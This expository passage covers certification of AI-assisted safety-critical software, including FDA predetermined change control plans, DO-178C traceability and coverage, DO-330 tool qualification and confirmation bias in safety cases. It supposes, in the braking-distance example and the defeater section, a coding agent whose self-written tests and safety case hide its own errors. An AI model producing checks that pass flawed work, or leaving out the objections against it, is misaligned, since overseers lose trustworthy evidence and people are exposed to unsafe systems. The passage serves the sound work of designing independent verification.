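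The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in providing for updates. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with a medical device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, explain how they will be developed and validated, and assess their impact.

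*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025), a presentation for the FDA, describes what such a plan must contain. The requirements must include performance targets that the manufacturer sets in advance. The plan must explain how the manufacturer will collect data, ensure its quality, determine the right answers and keep the test data away from developers. It must also state when retraining happens, how users will learn of an update, and whether updates are automatic and the same everywhere.

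In their example, an imaging system highlights possible cancers, and its plan allows faster processing if accuracy stays above a set level. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new submission. A version for use with a different dose of the imaging drug needs one, because the plan doesn't cover that change. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission too. The plans are optional, and Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices don't use them.

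### Traceability and coverage

Aviation needs new guidance because its main software standard, DO-178C, assumes that engineers write code to meet explicit requirements. They must link each system requirement to more detailed software requirements, then to code and tests. They can follow these links down to find anything missing, and up to find code that no requirement calls for.

Coverage analysis checks the same thing by running the program. Engineers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests run. If no test reaches a line, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome. If a car brakes when "an obstacle is close and the car is moving, or the driver presses the pedal", four well-chosen tests out of the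 eight possible combinations are enough to show this.

Neither method reveals much about a neural network. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that machine learning infers functions from data rather than hard-coding them from requirements, so there is little to trace. A simple feed-forward network also performs nearly the same calculations for every image, so a single test can cover almost all its code. EASA's concept paper therefore keeps the traditional process for the system's requirements and adds a separate one for data and training.

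Code written by an agent can be traced to requirements and covered by tests, but this is weaker evidence if the agent also writes the tests and the traceability links. Suppose a car must brake when an obstacle is 34 metres from its front bumper, but the agent's code measures the distance from the camera, 2 metres further back. If the agent uses the same measurement in its test, the code passes with full coverage and a link to the right requirement, yet the car brakes 2 metres too late.

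DO-178C requires independence for many checks on critical software, meaning that someone other than the developer, or a suitable tool, must perform them. The standard dates from 2011 and doesn't address whether a second copy of the same language model is independent. Copies of a model can misread requirements in the same way, so running a check in a separate session shouldn't be enough to make it independent.

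### Qualifying the checker instead of the agent

DO-330, the companion standard on tools, explains how to show that a tool is reliable enough for its role. Developers need to qualify a tool if nobody verifies its output and it replaces, reduces or automates a step that the main standard requires. The strictest of the five qualification levels is for tools that could introduce an error into the most critical software. A tool that can only fail to detect an error needs a much less strict level.

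A coding agent that writes flight software without further checks would need the strictest level. Its developers would have to specify what the agent does, show that it does so, and repeat much of the work after a model update. This doesn't look feasible for a large language model. The alternative is to verify everything the agent produces and qualify the checker. An EASA (2026) paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific states that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". The agent's model can then change daily, provided each new version of the code passes the same checks.

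Fully verifying an AI agent's work is difficult because each tool checks only part of it. A proof checker can confirm that the braking code meets its formal specification, but other checks have to cover timing, memory use and the compiled program. The proof checker itself also needs serious scrutiny, since researchers have found flaws in Lean's kernel and runtime. A qualified tool can measure the coverage of the agent's tests, but it can't check whether the expected results are right. It can also confirm that every requirement is linked to code, but not that the code does what the requirement means. A formal proof can replace many of those links, but only after someone has confirmed that the specification matches the intended meaning, including that it measures distance from the bumper.

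Qualifying the checker can therefore replace qualifying the agent for the step from specification to code. People still have to check that the specification matches what they want. Carmakers have less guidance because ISO/PAS 8800 provides no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. But the older car standard, ISO 26262, applies a similar principle to tools in general. It requires less qualification for a tool if other steps are likely to catch its errors.

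### Confirmation bias

The best-known criticism of safety cases is that their authors begin with the conclusion. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool", according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argues that the format itself encourages people to look for evidence that supports the claim.

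Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. This concession is notable because Habli and Hawkins helped create AMLAS. Hobbs goes further and says that earlier research found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Hobbs's own experiment tested the narrower question of whether the notation affects the structure of the argument. There is still little direct evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents.

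The main reply is to make the search for objections, or defeaters, part of the method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for a systematic search, and its supporters also build counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe. But authors can choose their objections selectively too. *Defeater Cards* warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look more rigorous than it is, and notes that people can manipulate numerical confidence measures in the same way.

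If one agent writes the code, the tests and the safety case, its list of defeaters may omit the misreading that caused a bug. A team would do better to have people or agents who had no part in the development look for defeaters, and to reward them for those that prove correct. They should also be able to test the system itself. In a car, for example, a delay in the brakes is easy to miss in an argument about equations, but one emergency stop with a pressure sensor would reveal it.
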